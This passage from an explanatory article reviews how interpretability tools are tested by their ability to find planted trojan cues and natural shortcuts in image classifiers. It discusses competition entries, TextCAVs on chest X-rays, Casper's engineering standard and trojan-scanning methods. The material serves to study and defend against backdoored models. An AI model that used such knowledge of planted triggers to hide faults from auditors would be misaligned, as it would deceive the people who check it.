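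Natural links also caused problems for other entries. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to hide the planted cue behind stronger features the network had learned for the class. They maximised a cosine similarity instead, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Moore and colleagues penalised patches that resembled the target class.

Both entries that found all four secret cues compared the faulty network with a normal classifier. TextCAVs listed words that the faulty network was more sensitive to than an ordinary ImageNet network was. RFLA-Gen2 looked for classes that the faulty network confused but a normal one didn't. An auditor can download a normal ImageNet classifier, but may not have one for a hospital's X-rays. A second classifier trained on the same hospital's data would probably learn the same shortcut.

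The synthesised images still needed interpretation. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) contains the captions that FEUD produced. The captions for the fork and the doughnut describe a fork on a plate and three doughnuts in a bag, but the caption for the apple describes someone holding "a blue and green object".

No entry was best in every respect, and style faults remained hard to find. The organisers suggest that current tools may be unable to show style cues, or that people may be unable to recognise them. A real classifier could learn style faults from data like the COVID-19 radiographs whose classes differed in sharpness and contrast.

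### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) applied *TextCAVs* to chest X-rays. The method works like TCAV but uses text instead of example photographs. A learned linear map converts the text features of a model like CLIP into the classifier's activation space. The gradient of the class score in the second-to-last layer is the same for every image, so once the map is learned, testing a new concept requires only a phrase.

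Their faulty classifier had learned to associate support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with a collapsed lung. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their effect on that class. Of the top 50, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a normal classifier. The difference is clear, but the 13 are hard to interpret because nobody planted a fault in the normal classifier, so there is no known answer to check them against. They could be noise, or the normal classifier could also be using tubes as a cue, as Zech and colleagues suspected of networks trained to find another kind of collapsed lung.

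Later studies have used planted or known shortcuts in newer models, many of them vision transformers. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) includes a classifier that should detect blond hair but learns to rely on signs of gender. The test images balance hair colour and gender, so accuracy depends on recognising hair colour rather than gender.

A planted shortcut is useful only if the network learns it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used photographs of waterbirds and land birds whose backgrounds indicated the type of bird. The three models it tested did not seem to have learned this link, so the resulting score was uninformative and the paper dropped it. The success rates in the 2023 benchmark guard against this problem by confirming that every cue changed the network's answers.

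Other researchers use documented natural faults. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked at seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, such as graffiti for "freight car". Its circuits contained the shortcut in each class, and switching off the corresponding feature made the network less reliant on it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches the circuits of a vision transformer for shortcuts automatically. Its examples include "freight car" and "hummingbird". Natural faults are more realistic than a planted link between forks and cicadas, but the list of known ones is short and certainly incomplete, so a method that reports an undocumented shortcut could be right or wrong.

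### Judging explanations by their use

The benchmark grew out of a broader argument that Stephen Casper makes in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts begun in 2023. He argues that there is a large gap between interpretability research and its practical applications, and that if researchers want interpretability tools to make AI systems safe, the tools should help with real problems.

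*EIS II*, the second post, illustrates this with a Google image classifier that mislabelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. An imaginary researcher, Alice, traces the neurons and weights that seem to be involved and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. An engineer would judge her work mainly by whether it helps anyone stop the mistakes, and evidence that certain neurons respond to faces doesn't show that it does.

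One objection is that success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Casper and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark, because networks tend to learn planted links especially strongly. Strength can't be the whole story, since people found the natural objects more easily than the patches with the best methods, although the objects triggered the wrong label much less often. (The comparison isn't exact, because the options for natural objects were words and the others were pictures.)

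Planted links are also arbitrary. A fork looks out of place in an image for "cicada", but a viewer may not realise that noodles in an image for "wok" are a shortcut, because they look normal there. Penalising resemblance to the target class, as some entries did, helps to isolate an arbitrary cue but could suppress a natural shortcut that shares features with the class.

The researchers did find natural faults with SNAFUE in a ResNet-18 without planted ones. Pictures of cats could make the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pictures of red or orange cars could make it predict "fiddler crab". The researchers also found working patches for all nine earlier cases they knew of in which pasting one natural image into another had fooled an ImageNet classifier, including the three from the Activation Atlas work, which had relied on people to spot the link between the pasted image and the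 error.

The method was much weaker for unrelated classes. Of 1,000 patches meant to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one worked on at least half of the photographs. The experiments are good evidence that a synthesis tool can find real faults, but no one knows how many it missed.

Others object to the standard itself. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques, and compares doing without them to doing epidemiology without genetics. It also agrees with part of Casper's case, and urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which is about language models, warns that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". A tool might produce helpful explanations that don't describe what happens inside the model.

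These aims call for different tests. In the 2023 benchmark, images of inner units were less helpful than images of the class itself. They are therefore a poor tool for finding this kind of fault, but they could still show accurately what those units detect. The account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 could likewise be correct without helping anyone find a fork. But someone who recommends a tool for auditing classifiers is claiming that it is useful, and that claim should be judged by the engineering standard.

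Researchers can also use known answers to test people who trace circuits. Casper challenged others to work out the rule behind a CNN's training labels by studying the trained network. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports a confirmed solution, supported by intervention experiments on the network. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* warns that choosing convenient problems may give the impression that networks generally learn neat programs, when many may do something closer to interpolation.

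### What a user must know beforehand

A user who suspects that forks trigger a fault doesn't need an explanation tool to check. The planted fault makes the classifier label 30.8% of fork photographs as cicadas, so if the results are independent, ten such photographs have about a 97% chance of producing at least one error. Casper and colleagues make the same argument against heat maps, that a user who already has images containing the cue may do as well or better by examining the classifier's answers directly.

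Even a user who didn't suspect the cue might notice the forks by looking through all the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada", provided the test set contained some forks. But reviewing errors would not reveal the smiley or the elephant skin, because ordinary test photographs don't contain them.

| Method | What the user needs beforehand | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or swapping a cue | The suspected cue | How much it changes the answer |
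| Reviewing errors | Labelled images that happen to contain the cue | Which images go wrong |
| Heat map | An image that contains the cue | Where the cue might be |
| TCAV or TextCAVs | Examples or a description of the cue | Whether it raises the class score |
| Synthesised images | The class to inspect | What the cue might look like |

Synthesised images require the least from an auditor, but an auditor who doesn't suspect any particular class would have to inspect ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

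Behavioural tests can use other models to check many more cues than a person could. *SpurLens* (2025) uses object detectors to sort photographs by how clearly a suspected cue appears in them, then compares the answers of models that process both images and text. The choice of detector matters, because some detectors report objects in many images and others in almost none. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 natural shortcuts and found that even leading models often relied on them. Both methods work without access to the weights, but can test only cues that a person or a model has proposed.

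*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) detects whether a network has a planted fault, but does not find the cue that triggers it. On ResNet-18 networks, the method's accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 100% across eight kinds of planted fault and five training data sets, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use such a scan to choose which networks to examine further, but would need another method to identify the cue, such as a fork or a smiley.
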